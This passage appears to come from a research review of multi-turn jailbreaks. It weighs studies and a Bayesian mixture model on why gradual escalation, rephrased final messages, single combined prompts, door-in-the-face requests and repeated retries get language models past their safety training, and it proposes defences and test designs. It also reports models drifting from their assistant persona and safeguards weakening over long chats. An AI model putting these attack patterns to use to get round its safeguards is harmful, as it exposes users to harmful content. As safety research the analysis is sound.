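Theorem 3 of Wolf and colleagues is about how long the user's messages are compared with the model's replies. The tests above mostly control the number of turns, exchanges or attempts instead. Li, Han and colleagues gave their testers a time limit but did not penalize them for using more messages or more text. Anthropic's account of its multi-turn method doesn't give the number of turns or the length of the messages.

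Five one-line messages and five page-long messages both count as five turns. By the theorem's estimates, the guarantee needs at least four sentences per message when replies are two sentences long, so the one-line messages would be below the minimum and the page-long messages far above it. A success rate for five-turn conversations combines both kinds, so an operator can't tell from it whether a tighter limit on message length would have prevented any of the successes.

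A tester could find out by lowering the per-turn limit in steps while keeping the goals, turns, attempts and judge fixed, and recording the length of every message and reply. The 537 human conversations from 2024 allow only part of this analysis. Li, Han and colleagues published the testers' messages, so anyone can measure their length, but removed the model's replies to keep harmful content out of circulation.

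## Is it the history that works, or the extra attempts?

A user who sends five messages instead of one gives the model more text to read, but also gets five chances at a bad reply and can use each refusal to improve the next message. Success rates by number of turns don't separate these effects. *AutoAdv* (2025), a study of an automated attack program, reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the increase to gradual steering of the conversation. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. That estimate is probably too high, because some goals are harder than others, but extra attempts alone could explain most of the increase.

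*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found substantial differences between single-turn and multi-turn success rates, but the researchers ran each prompt only once and acknowledge that random variation may explain part of these differences.

### Four explanations

A long history may weaken safety training whatever it contains, so that only the amount of text matters, or the messages may have to build on one another in a particular order. Li and colleagues call these the accumulation and organization hypotheses. Repeated attempts could also succeed without any help from the history, since each message draws another reply from a distribution that includes some bad ones. Or the user may learn better wording from the refusals, in which case the final message would work just as well in a new chat.

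The explanations predict different results when a tester changes the history but keeps the final message and counts only one reply to it.

| Explanation | History removed | History shuffled | Unrelated text of the same length instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | Success falls | No change | No change |
| Order | Success falls | Success falls | Success falls |
| Attempts | No change | No change | No change |
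| Wording | No change | No change | No change |

The explanations based on extra attempts and better wording predict the same results here because neither depends on what the model has read. To separate them, a tester can send the original request and the final message once each in new chats. The final message will succeed more often than the original if the user has learned better wording, and equally often if only the number of attempts matters.

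Under the mixture theory of Wolf and colleagues, a longer history helps only if its sentences are evidence for P₋, the ill-behaved component, so unrelated text of the same length shouldn't work. The evidence in a sentence can also depend on what came before it, so shuffling the sentences may matter, but the theory doesn't predict by how much. These predictions don't match any single row.

### Repeating a request and building up to it

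Li and colleagues tested the first two explanations in August 2026. In one experiment, they tried each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection similar to HarmBench, in three ways. The first was to ask once. The second was to repeat the request up to ten times in the same conversation, rewording it slightly after each refusal. The third was to use a published attack that starts with safe, related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones, also with a limit of ten turns.

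| Model | Asked once | Repeated | Gradual build-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

With 100 requests, the difference between 12% and 18% on GPT-4o could easily be chance, but the difference between 18% and 71% could not. Persistence within a conversation and slight rewording therefore had little effect.

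Extra attempts still matter. Ten independent attempts at 12% each would succeed at least once 72% of the time, about as often as the gradual build-up did. The repeated requests did far worse, so they can't have been independent. One likely reason is that GPT-4o refuses some requests however often it receives them. Another is that its earlier refusals stayed in the context, which lowers the chance of success according to the mixture theory. Starting a new chat for each attempt avoids the second problem. In the CoFiBreak tests described earlier, ten separate attempts raised the success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 from 13% to 53%.

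The comparison doesn't isolate the order of the messages either. Li and colleagues matched the conversations by number of turns, but a refusal is usually shorter than a full answer, so the gradual conversations probably contained more text. The program that wrote those conversations could also change course after a refusal. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same gradual attack on GPT-4o, the attack's own judge gave a success rate of 87%, but all three of their judges agreed on success in only 18% of cases.

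### The same turns in a different order

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues controlled the history more tightly. They asked seven open models 50 harmful questions, each after a series of related questions with severity labels from an existing dataset. They kept the number of turns the same and compared questions of rising severity with repeated mild questions and with questions in random order.

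| Model | Rising severity | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Rising severity had the highest rate on every model, but it tied with repetition on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. On Qwen2, the three rates differed by at most three questions out of 50. Rising severity had a large advantage over both alternatives only on Llama 3.

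The Vicuna results are the hardest to explain by the number of turns alone. Success fell by more than 70 points when the questions came in random order rather than in order of rising severity, though the number of turns was the same. Mild questions worked as well as escalating ones, so the drop doesn't show that escalation was necessary. A severe question near the beginning may have provoked a refusal that stayed in the history. If so, the order mattered mainly because it determined how many refusals came before the final question.

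Li and colleagues conclude only that the advantage is "consistent with a contribution from intent organization beyond accumulated context volume", a suitably cautious claim given the evidence. All the models in the two experiments date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models may respond differently to both repetition and escalation.

A more direct test keeps the final question fixed and edits only the earlier text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They shuffled the earlier turns of each conversation three times and averaged the scores that a judge gave the resulting replies. Compliance fell substantially, although the model had read the same material. It also fell when they cut each earlier turn to 30% or 50% of its length.

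Shuffling changed neither the wording of the final question nor the amount of text, so neither can explain its effect. In another of their results, the model complied less when it read the last two earlier turns than when it read only the last one, which also counts against the amount of text as an explanation. The extra turn seems to have reduced compliance because the beginning of the conversation was missing. But shuffling can also make a conversation incoherent, and a model might become more cautious just because the text no longer makes sense.

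Li, Zhang and colleagues then removed the history by having their program send each message to Llama 3 8B as a separate request. The success rate on JailbreakBench dropped by 25.5 points from 94%, so the program still achieved most of its goals when the model couldn't see earlier turns. The program could use up to seven turns with retries, and it adapted its requests to the replies, so the repeated attempts and adapted wording together explain more of its success than the history does.

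They also offer an interpretation, similar to the mixture theory, in which each turn is evidence that shifts the model from refusal towards compliance. But their program replaced refusals in the history with harmless text, which a customer typing into a website can't do. The results are therefore better evidence of what text influences a model than of what an ordinary user could achieve.

Experiments that vary only the number of turns don't show whether the history or the extra attempts matter. *SEMA* (2026) trained an attack program with limits of one, three, five, seven and ten turns, and it was most successful with seven. The researchers suggest that more turns and longer messages may both help, and that their small attacking model may have been too weak to write good ten-turn conversations. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), success on one task with a Mistral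 model fell as the number of generated turns rose from one to three, while results for other tasks and models varied. Here too, the extra turns may have made the program harder to train. In both studies, changing the number of turns changed the attacker's task as well as the amount of text the target model received.

### Removing the early messages

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, started from attacks that had already succeeded. They removed messages from the beginning, sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, and let the model write new replies. Their "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that reached the original judge score, within a small tolerance. Dividing it by the original number of messages gives a ratio, which is 0.5 if the last two messages of a four-message attack are enough.

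In 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, the ratio averaged 0.51, or about 2.6 messages out of five. For attacks with only two messages, the ratio can only be 0.5 or 1. It averaged 0.73 for one attack program and 0.68 for another, so the final message was enough by itself in 54% and 64% of their attacks, respectively.

Replies are random, so every history length the researchers try is another attempt. If they replay each length once and take the shortest that works, a lucky reply to a short history can make the earlier messages look useless. This may be why half the history seemed unnecessary at first.

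The shop example shows how large this effect can be. With two-sentence messages, the customer needed seven messages to bring the rude writer's weight to 0.96, and every message added the same amount of evidence. Suppose we replay the last message, then the last two, and so on, with the assistant refusing until the final message each time. The chance of a rude final reply is 5% with one message, 52% with four and 96% with seven. On average, the first rude reply would come with a history of 3.7 messages, or 0.53 of the full seven, even though each of the seven made a rude reply more likely.

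A model unaffected by the history could produce nearly the same ratio. If each replay of a five-message attack had a 20% chance of success regardless of length, the average ratio would be 0.51 among attacks that succeeded again at some length. About a third of the attacks would fail at every length, so the share of failures would help to identify this case. Running each length many times would be more informative, because it would show how the probability of success changes with each message. Wei and colleagues suggest repeated replays as an improvement.

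Their measurement still shows that not every successful attack needed its whole history. Some shorter versions also worked, and in many two-turn attacks the final message alone was enough. If the shop's operator finds six harmless-looking turns before the rude reply, the attack didn't necessarily need all six.

### Conversations rewritten as one prompt

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took the 537 successful human conversations from 2024 and combined the user's messages from each into a single prompt, in their original order and without the model's replies. They used three fixed layouts for these prompts. For comparison, they sent the original messages one at a time to the same models. An automated judge scored the replies.

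| Model | Conversation | One prompt, range over three layouts | Success with any of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

In twelve comparisons between a conversation and one single-prompt layout, the single prompt had a higher success rate in six, once by only 0.1 points, and a lower rate in the other six. All three layouts did worse than the conversation on Llama 3 70B.

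The paper's largest gain, 17.5 points on GPT-4o, comes from the last column. That column gives the single prompts three attempts and the conversation one, so it overstates the benefit of combining the messages. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is the best case. Their stricter measure, the share of replies with the highest possible harm score, fell in ten of the twelve comparisons when the messages were combined. So a combined prompt often produced some harmful content, but less often a reply that the judge scored as completely harmful.

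This test also put the conversations at a disadvantage. Ha and colleagues sent messages that people had adapted to other models, and judged only the last reply, so they would have missed earlier successes. A user who could adapt the messages to the model being tested would probably have done better.

The results fit the mixture theory fairly well. A combined prompt contains the same messages without any polite replies to outweigh, which is why Theorem 1 requires less text than Theorem 3. The theory therefore predicts that the combined prompt will work at least as well as the conversation, provided the original replies resisted the attack and the new layout doesn't change the evidence in the messages. The lower rates on Llama 3 70B suggest that at least one of these conditions doesn't hold for that model.

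Some messages also lose their purpose outside a conversation. Ha and colleagues found that tactics that respond to a refusal seemed to need several turns. This is expected, because the combined prompt contains no refusal to respond to.

A combined prompt can also include the model's replies. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues pasted complete conversations into a single user message and examined Llama 3 8B's internal activations as it processed the final harmful reply. They trained a classifier to distinguish activations on harmful and harmless text. It gave nearly identical results for the pasted and the real conversations, and the pasted versions generally still worked as attacks. The markers that show who wrote each line therefore made little difference to this model.

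The earlier text itself made a difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the final reply fixed and varied how many of the latest turns came before it. With more turns, the classifier tended to label less of the reply as harmful, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn. The study covers only five conversations, all successful, and the researchers caution that the classifier may be picking up some other difference from its single-turn training data. But the result supports the idea that a model can treat the same words differently because of the text before them, even without an actual conversation.

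### Finding a message and using it

These results conflict less than they seem to. Ha and colleagues removed the turns but kept all the user's messages in order, so their combined prompts preserve the organisation that Li and colleagues consider important. Wei and colleagues also kept the later messages in order. Both studies started with conversations that had already succeeded, whose messages someone had to find first.

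A customer might spend three turns learning which requests the shop's assistant refuses, and then write a fourth message that works. Sending only that message in a new chat may produce the same reply, in which case the customer needed the earlier turns only to work out what to write. Wei and colleagues stress this distinction between discovering an attack and recovering it. Their replay shows what text the model must be given to produce the reply, whereas a success rate for complete attacks also depends on what the attacker had to learn.

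The final wording can sometimes account for nearly all of an attack's success. *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) describes a program that writes an artificial dialogue history and then rephrases the harmful request. Leaving out the history made no evident difference to the success rate, and the researchers attribute the attack's strength mainly to the rephrased request. Li, Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, measured a drop of 25.5 points when they removed the history from their own attack. Both results can be right because the two programs work differently, and the term "multi-turn jailbreak" covers attacks that include a history whether or not they rely on it.

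Extra attempts also help some attacks more than others. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the smaller budget lowered one attack's success rate on GPT-5 by 35 points and barely changed another's. In a separate experiment, they ran one fixed strategy repeatedly, with enough randomness to produce a different conversation each time. After enough runs, it succeeded about as often as a program that planned a new strategy for every run. A user may therefore find a successful conversation by trying repeatedly, without understanding why it works.

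### A test with a strict message limit

None of these studies shows whether a user who can write only short messages benefits from conversation. Ha and colleagues' combined prompts averaged about 1,100 tokens, and the original conversations averaged 5.4 user messages, so the individual messages averaged no more than about 200 tokens. Under a limit of 200 tokens per message, a user could send a typical message from these conversations but not a typical combined prompt, even though the combined prompt works when there is no limit.

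The reported 60% saving in tokens doesn't change this. The count for conversations includes the model's replies, while the count for single prompts leaves them out. The user writes roughly the same amount of text in both cases.

A tester could separate the explanations by giving the same attacker the same short limit on message length and the same number of messages under three conditions.

| Condition | Attacker can learn from earlier replies | Model reads earlier turns |
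| --- | --- | --- |
| The original request in new chats | No | No |
| Adapted messages in new chats | Yes | No |
| Adapted messages in one conversation | Yes | Yes |

If adapted messages in new chats do better than the repeated original, the attacker has learned useful wording. If a conversation does better still, the history has helped as well. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) already includes a baseline close to the adapted messages in new chats. The attacking program can query the target model up to five times and improve its request after each reply, but the target never sees the earlier attempts. The study's conversations are also limited to five turns, though the amount of text may still differ.

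The tester could then take the final message from each conversation, successful or not, and send it separately after the original history, a shuffled version of that history, and unrelated text of the same length. The tester would need to collect many replies for each version, so that one lucky reply doesn't count as an effect of the history. Including unsuccessful conversations matters because some of the successful ones will have succeeded by chance.

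We can use the shop example to predict how new chats compare with one conversation. Suppose sentences and refusals carry the same evidence as before, and the customer sends seven messages and counts any rude reply as a success.

| Message limit | Seven new chats | One conversation of seven messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence | 5% | 1% |
| Two sentences | 31% | Over 99% |

The customer does better by starting again each time when messages are one sentence long, but continuing the conversation is far more effective when they are two sentences long. The two approaches work equally well at 1.5 sentences, the length at which a message cancels the effect of one refusal.

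A tester could make the same comparison on a real model while lowering the message limit in steps, as in the experiment suggested earlier. If conversations stopped working better than adapted messages in new chats below some limit, that would be evidence that the limit prevents the history from helping the attacker. The operator would still have to deal with the new chats, since a message limit doesn't restrict how many an attacker can start.

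## Do the model's own replies hold it back or carry it along?

In the shop example so far, every reply before the rude one has been a polite refusal, which lowers the log-odds. But the assistant can also partly comply, for example with a mildly sarcastic remark. The rude writer makes such remarks far more often than the polite one, so once the remark is in the history, it counts as evidence for the rude writer, even though the assistant wrote it.

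### How one compliant reply changes the odds

Suppose a refusal still subtracts 3 from the log-odds and a partly compliant reply adds 3. If these are the only two kinds of reply, the polite writer must refuse about 95% of the time and the rude writer about 5% of the time.

A customer who can send only one sentence per message gains 2 from each message. A refusal brings the change for the whole turn to −1, and a compliant reply brings it to +5. If the chance of a compliant reply is p, the average change per turn is

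5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1.

The customer therefore loses ground on average until p passes one in six, and gains ground after that.

| Replies so far | Log-odds after the next message | Current weight of P₋ | Chance that the next reply complies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −4.9 | 0.007 | 5.4% |
| One refusal | −5.9 | 0.003 | 5.0% |
| Two refusals | −6.9 | 0.001 | 4.8% |
| One compliant reply | 0.1 | 0.52 | 52% |
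| A compliant reply, then a refusal | −0.9 | 0.29 | 31% |
| Two compliant replies | 5.1 | 0.99 | 95% |

The customer starts well below the threshold. A single compliant reply takes the conversation far above it, and one refusal afterwards doesn't bring it back down. If the customer keeps sending one-sentence messages, 79% of the conversations that open with a compliant reply settle into a state where the assistant nearly always complies, compared with 7% of those that open with a refusal.

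Wolf and colleagues' bound on reply resistance does not include this help, because their proof assumes that the polite writer wrote every reply. A real conversation may therefore need less text to misalign the model than the theorem gives.

### The average weight stays the same

It might seem that a model's replies must push the weight in one direction or the other. In an exact mixture, they don't. Suppose the current weight of P₋ is w just before a reply. The model produces reply a with probability P(a), and Bayes' rule then changes the weight to wP₋(a)/P(a), where every probability is conditional on the history. The expected new weight is

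Σ P(a) × wP₋(a)/P(a) = w Σ P₋(a) = w,

since the probabilities of all possible replies under P₋ add up to one.

The shop's figures confirm this. After the customer's first message, the weight is 0.0073. The model has a 5.4% chance of complying, which would raise the weight to 0.129, while a refusal would lower it to 0.0004. The expected weight after the reply is therefore still 0.0073.

The model's replies push some conversations towards steady refusal and others towards steady compliance, while the average weight stays where the customer's text put it. If the customer's messages carried no evidence, one conversation in a thousand would eventually settle into compliance, a fraction exactly equal to the prior weight α. About 11% do so when the messages are one sentence long and each adds 2, and all of them do when the messages are two sentences long and each adds 4, because then even a turn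 that ends in a refusal gains 1.

The 11% is consistent with the one-in-six threshold, even though this customer's log-odds fall on average at first, because the threshold concerns the average log-odds and the 11% follows from the average weight. When the weight is already close to zero, a refusal can hardly lower it further, but a compliant reply can raise it a great deal. The weight therefore falls in most conversations, while the few in which it rises pull up the average. In the earlier version of this example, the one-sentence customer had a total chance of only about 1.2%, because the polite writer never gave in at all.

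A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a related property. When the order of the data carries no information, an exact Bayesian's predictions should stay the same on average as samples from those predictions are added to the data. Falck and colleagues found violations in three experiments and concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Order matters in a conversation, so their result doesn't refute the mixture theory for chats. But it suggests that a model's own output may shift its later behaviour in a consistent direction, whereas the replies in an exact mixture can't shift the weight that way.

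### Do refusals lead to more refusals?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models series of similar questions from two collections that test refusals. The models refused a question about 90% of the time if they had refused the previous one, but only 30% to 33% of the time if they had answered it.

Similar questions tend to get similar treatment, so the gap of nearly 60 points doesn't measure the effect of the earlier reply alone. Simhi and colleagues therefore also compared replies to the same question after different earlier replies, using Llama 3.1 8B. On one collection, the model refused 44% of the time after a refusal and 27% after an answer. On the other, the figures were 17% and 12%. These gaps of 17 and 5 points have the direction that the theory predicts, but they are far smaller. (They also come from one model and from questions that it sometimes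 refused and sometimes answered.)

The most recent reply had the strongest influence, and the replies two and three turns back had smaller effects. In the shop example, by contrast, every refusal subtracts 3, however old it is. This difference is weaker evidence against the mixture than it seems, because once the weight is near zero, one more refusal hardly changes the probability of the next reply. The effect of topic is harder to fit into the toy version. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated, most of the persistence disappeared. A refusal to discuss weapons may be little evidence of how the model will answer a question about medical advice.

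The gap is much larger in conversations with automated attackers. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports an average success rate of 54.7% after five turns. In the 29% of conversations that opened with a refusal, the rate was 6.6%, which implies about 74% for the rest. The shop's similar figures of 7% and 79% are invented. The real gap could also arise because a model is more likely to refuse straight away when it would refuse the goal in any wording.

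To isolate a refusal's effect, a researcher has to add one to a conversation and leave the rest unchanged. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this in their study of state-dependent safety failures, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

### The state-dependent failure study

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a conversation as a path through hidden internal states, some of which lead to refusal and others to compliance. Their attack program retried a turn up to three times when a reply complied less than the previous one. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a safety failure.

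| Target model | Failure rate on HarmBench goals |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. They are also weak evidence of how the replies affect the model, because the program adapted its messages and kept refusals out of the history. When the researchers switched off the retries, refusals stayed in the history and the failure rate on Llama 3 8B fell by 19.7 points. But this also took away the program's extra attempts, so the refusals may account for only part of the drop.

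The controlled test inserted a refusal into an existing history and kept the final question fixed. Compliance fell wherever the refusal appeared, and most when it came late or replaced the opening. A late refusal would have a stronger effect if recent text influences the model more, as Simhi and colleagues found. Replacing the opening adds a refusal but also removes text that had set up the rest of the conversation, so the refusal may not explain all of that drop.

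This is the clearest support for treating refusals as evidence for P₊, since neither harder goals nor different final questions can explain it. But the researchers wrote the refusals, and a model's own refusals can have different effects because they often contain more than a "no".

### When a refusal makes the next request easier

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine commercial models in August 2026. Door-in-the-face is a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. Each of the 60 final requests was for a critical opinion about a type of institution, which is mild compared with HarmBench requests. The models received each request on its own, after a harmless factual question that they had answered, or after a larger version that they had usually refused.

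| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless answer | After refusing a larger request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
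| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

An earlier refusal lowered compliance on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the toy example predicts. It made no clear difference on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. On the other four Claude models it raised compliance, more than doubling it on Opus 5.

The mixture theory can explain some of this, because the whole reply counts as evidence, including anything after the refusal. Opus 5 ended 90% of its refusals with an offer to do something else, compared with 66% for Haiku 4.5. If the assistant offers a milder alternative, the transcript may well continue with the assistant providing it. But the offers can't be the whole explanation. Refusing an unrelated request also raised compliance on Opus 5, by 16.8 points, and the offers didn't help predict compliance once Jordan had accounted for the type of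 request and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

The increase also didn't extend to requests that the models had refused in public safety tests. Most of these were for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant with them, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. A refusal can therefore have opposite effects on the same model, depending on what the user asks for next, so a single value such as −3 per refusal is too simple even for one model.

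Earlier compliance had a more consistent effect in the experiments by Meincke and colleagues, where agreeing to a milder request made a model more likely to agree to the next one. On the version of GPT-5 mini that Jordan also tested, this raised the share of requests that the model didn't refuse from 33% to 66%. The harmless answers in Jordan's test instead lowered compliance on all nine models. This result fits the theory, because an ordinary factual exchange is what one would expect from the polite writer. It also means that an earlier answer doesn't make a model more compliant unless it resembles the behaviour that the user wants.

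Even where a model's refusals make further refusals more likely, a user's messages can outweigh that effect, as the shop customer's two-sentence messages do. The theory is therefore compatible with the lapses that Anthropic's reviewers noticed in Claude Fable 5.1, in which the model relaxed a limit it had set earlier.

### What changes inside the model

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured, turn by turn, how strongly the activations of Llama 3 8B pointed in a direction associated with refusal. At the last layer, the value was 2.35 for a plain harmful request. In their attack conversations, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

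About 94% of the decline came on the first turn, although Li, Zhang and colleagues describe it as a steady drift away from refusal. The mixture theory allows for such a jump if one message has a high enough likelihood ratio. But the wording also changed between the plain request and the first turn, so the drop doesn't measure the history's effect. The later changes, which could reflect the growing history, are small.

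*ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for making refusals more constructive, uses an internal signal to recognise requests that call for a refusal. One harmless exchange beforehand had little effect on this signal. It responded to 93.0% of harmful requests on their own and to 89.5% when a harmless exchange on a related topic came first. A longer history might have more effect.

A model may still represent a request as harmful when its refusal signal is low. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three open models under three attack programs. They looked for a direction that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones at the end of the user's message. The separation became clearer as the attacks went on, and it was clearer when the model had the full history than when it had only the latest message. This direction was only weakly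 related to one that separated successful attacks from failed ones.

That counts against the idea that such attacks work only by making a dangerous request look legitimate. If they did, the sign of harm should fade as the conversation goes on. The evidence is limited, though, because later messages may be easier to classify if they state the harmful aim more openly. Husieva and Alvarez also used the contrast between successful and failed attacks as a stand-in for refusal, and they didn't test whether changing either direction would change the outcome.

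Bullwinkel and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their classifier rated the model's final harmful reply as less harmful when more of the conversation came before it. But they examined the reply instead of the user's message, and trained their classifier on single-turn examples. Both findings could be true if a model's activations mark the request as harmful while its reply resembles the harmless replies before it.

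Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested whether the model's earlier replies contributed to this effect. They blocked those replies from influencing the final one and left the user's messages in place. In some conversations, the classifier then labelled more of the final reply as harmful, so the earlier replies had helped to make the final one look harmless. In others, blocking them made much less difference, so the user's messages were probably responsible. The test was small, but it separates the influence of the model's replies from that of the user's messages, which a success rate combines.

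The mixture theory describes all of this with one number, the current weight of P₋. It doesn't cover activations, so finding two partly separate signals there is consistent with it. But a model's internal signal for harm may not be a reliable estimate of that weight, because the signal can rise in the same conversation where the model starts to comply.

### Long conversations without an attacker

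If the user's text favours neither writer, the average weight in an exact mixture should stay the same however long the conversation runs. Ordinary long chats are therefore a useful comparison, although their users' messages may happen to favour one writer.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far three open models moved from their usual assistant persona. They built a scale for this by comparing the models' activations in that persona with their activations in hundreds of other roles. Other language models played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, though nobody was trying to make them misbehave.

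In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in the first turn and a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A model can therefore move away from the assistant persona without moving towards P₋, and still behave well in an unusual role.

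The drift results also differ from the mixture's log-odds equation, in which a message determines how far the weight moves, and the resulting weight also depends on everything before it. Lu and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with the content of the latest user message explaining 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply.

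If real models mostly follow the latest message, evidence from many short messages will build up less than the theorem assumes. However, position on this scale doesn't measure log-odds, and the simulated users were responding to the conversation, so their latest messages also reflected what had come before. Giving a model the same final message after different histories, as proposed earlier, would separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation.

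A model's own replies can also move a conversation in a predictable direction. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. The conversations started out alike for all the models, but each model's replies gradually moved towards a region of their own, as measured by text similarity. Repeated runs ended in comparable regions, as did conversations without assigned sides. When two different models debated, each tended to end closer to the other's region, though some models moved much more than others.

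In a mixture, separate runs should settle into different components in proportion to the components' starting weights. They could all end in the same region if one component started with nearly all the weight. That explanation is less plausible for the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in 2025, which Ko and Geiping also discuss. More than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to little more than symbols. A component that always writes in symbols can't have started with 90% of the weight, or most of the conversations would have opened in symbols.

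The theory could still fit this change if one component were defined to start with philosophy and later turn to symbols, but the change would then come from how that component behaves over time, not from a shift in the weights. A more natural explanation, which Ko and Geiping mention, is that each reply slightly exaggerates a tendency in the previous one and the exaggerations add up. An exact mixture whose components keep a fixed character doesn't allow this. Ko and Geiping's debates concerned style and opinion, not forbidden content, so they don't show whether harmful tendencies grow in the same way.

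Developers have seen safeguards weaken in long chats with real users. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point a user to a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%.

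In an exact mixture, the model's replies alone can't produce that decline, since they leave the average weight unchanged. The users' messages could produce it even if no user intends an attack. For example, someone in distress may write messages like those that often precede overly agreeable replies in the training data. The decline could also come from replies that reinforce one another, or from instructions losing influence as the text gets longer. To separate these causes, a developer would need the failure rate at each turn in conversations whose user messages are known to be neutral. OpenAI's account doesn't give failure rates by conversation length.

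## Which defences change the conditions for success?

The progress of the shop's customer depends on where the log-odds start, how far each piece of text moves them, and how much of that text the model reads. The shop can change all three. It can also check each reply before the customer sees it, but the theorems don't cover conversations with such checks.

| Defence | What it changes | Predicted effect |
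| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligning prompt at the start | Evidence for P₊, once | The customer needs a fixed amount of extra text |
| Reminder at every turn | Evidence for P₊, each turn | Each message has to be longer |
| Cap on message length | The customer's evidence per turn | No progress below a threshold |
| Cap on turns, or shortened history | How many turns add up | The log-odds stop rising |
| Safety training | α, β or the mixture itself | Anything from a short delay to full protection |
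| Choosing or blocking replies | What the customer sees | Depends mostly on the checker |

### An aligning prompt at the start

Operators commonly begin the model's text with instructions to behave well. Theorem 2 of Wolf and colleagues covers an aligning prompt s₀ of |s₀| sentences. With probability at least 1 − δ, a single misaligning prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

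sentences is then enough. (The published statement has log 1/δ in the first bracket, but the proof gives log 1/ε.) This is the total from Theorem 3 for a conversation with one reply, because the proof treats s₀ as text by P₊ that the user has to outweigh.

The shop's aligning prompt delays the customer but doesn't change which message lengths work. Suppose the prompt has four sentences and each subtracts 3 from the log-odds, which then start at −18.9 instead of −6.9. The customer now needs 11 sentences in a single prompt, instead of five, to bring the rude writer's weight to 0.96. With two-sentence messages and a refusal after each, the customer needs 19 messages instead of seven. But each turn still raises the log-odds by 1, and the threshold for making progress is still 1.5 sentences per message.

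This length is again only an upper limit on what the attacker needs. With the paper's estimates and δ = 0.1, a five-sentence aligning prompt raises the sufficient length from 1.7 to 12.7 sentences. In the experiment on Llama 2, the default aligning prompt delayed misalignment by only about one sentence. The two figures are compatible because β′ is an upper limit on the evidence an instruction can carry, and real instructions may carry much less.

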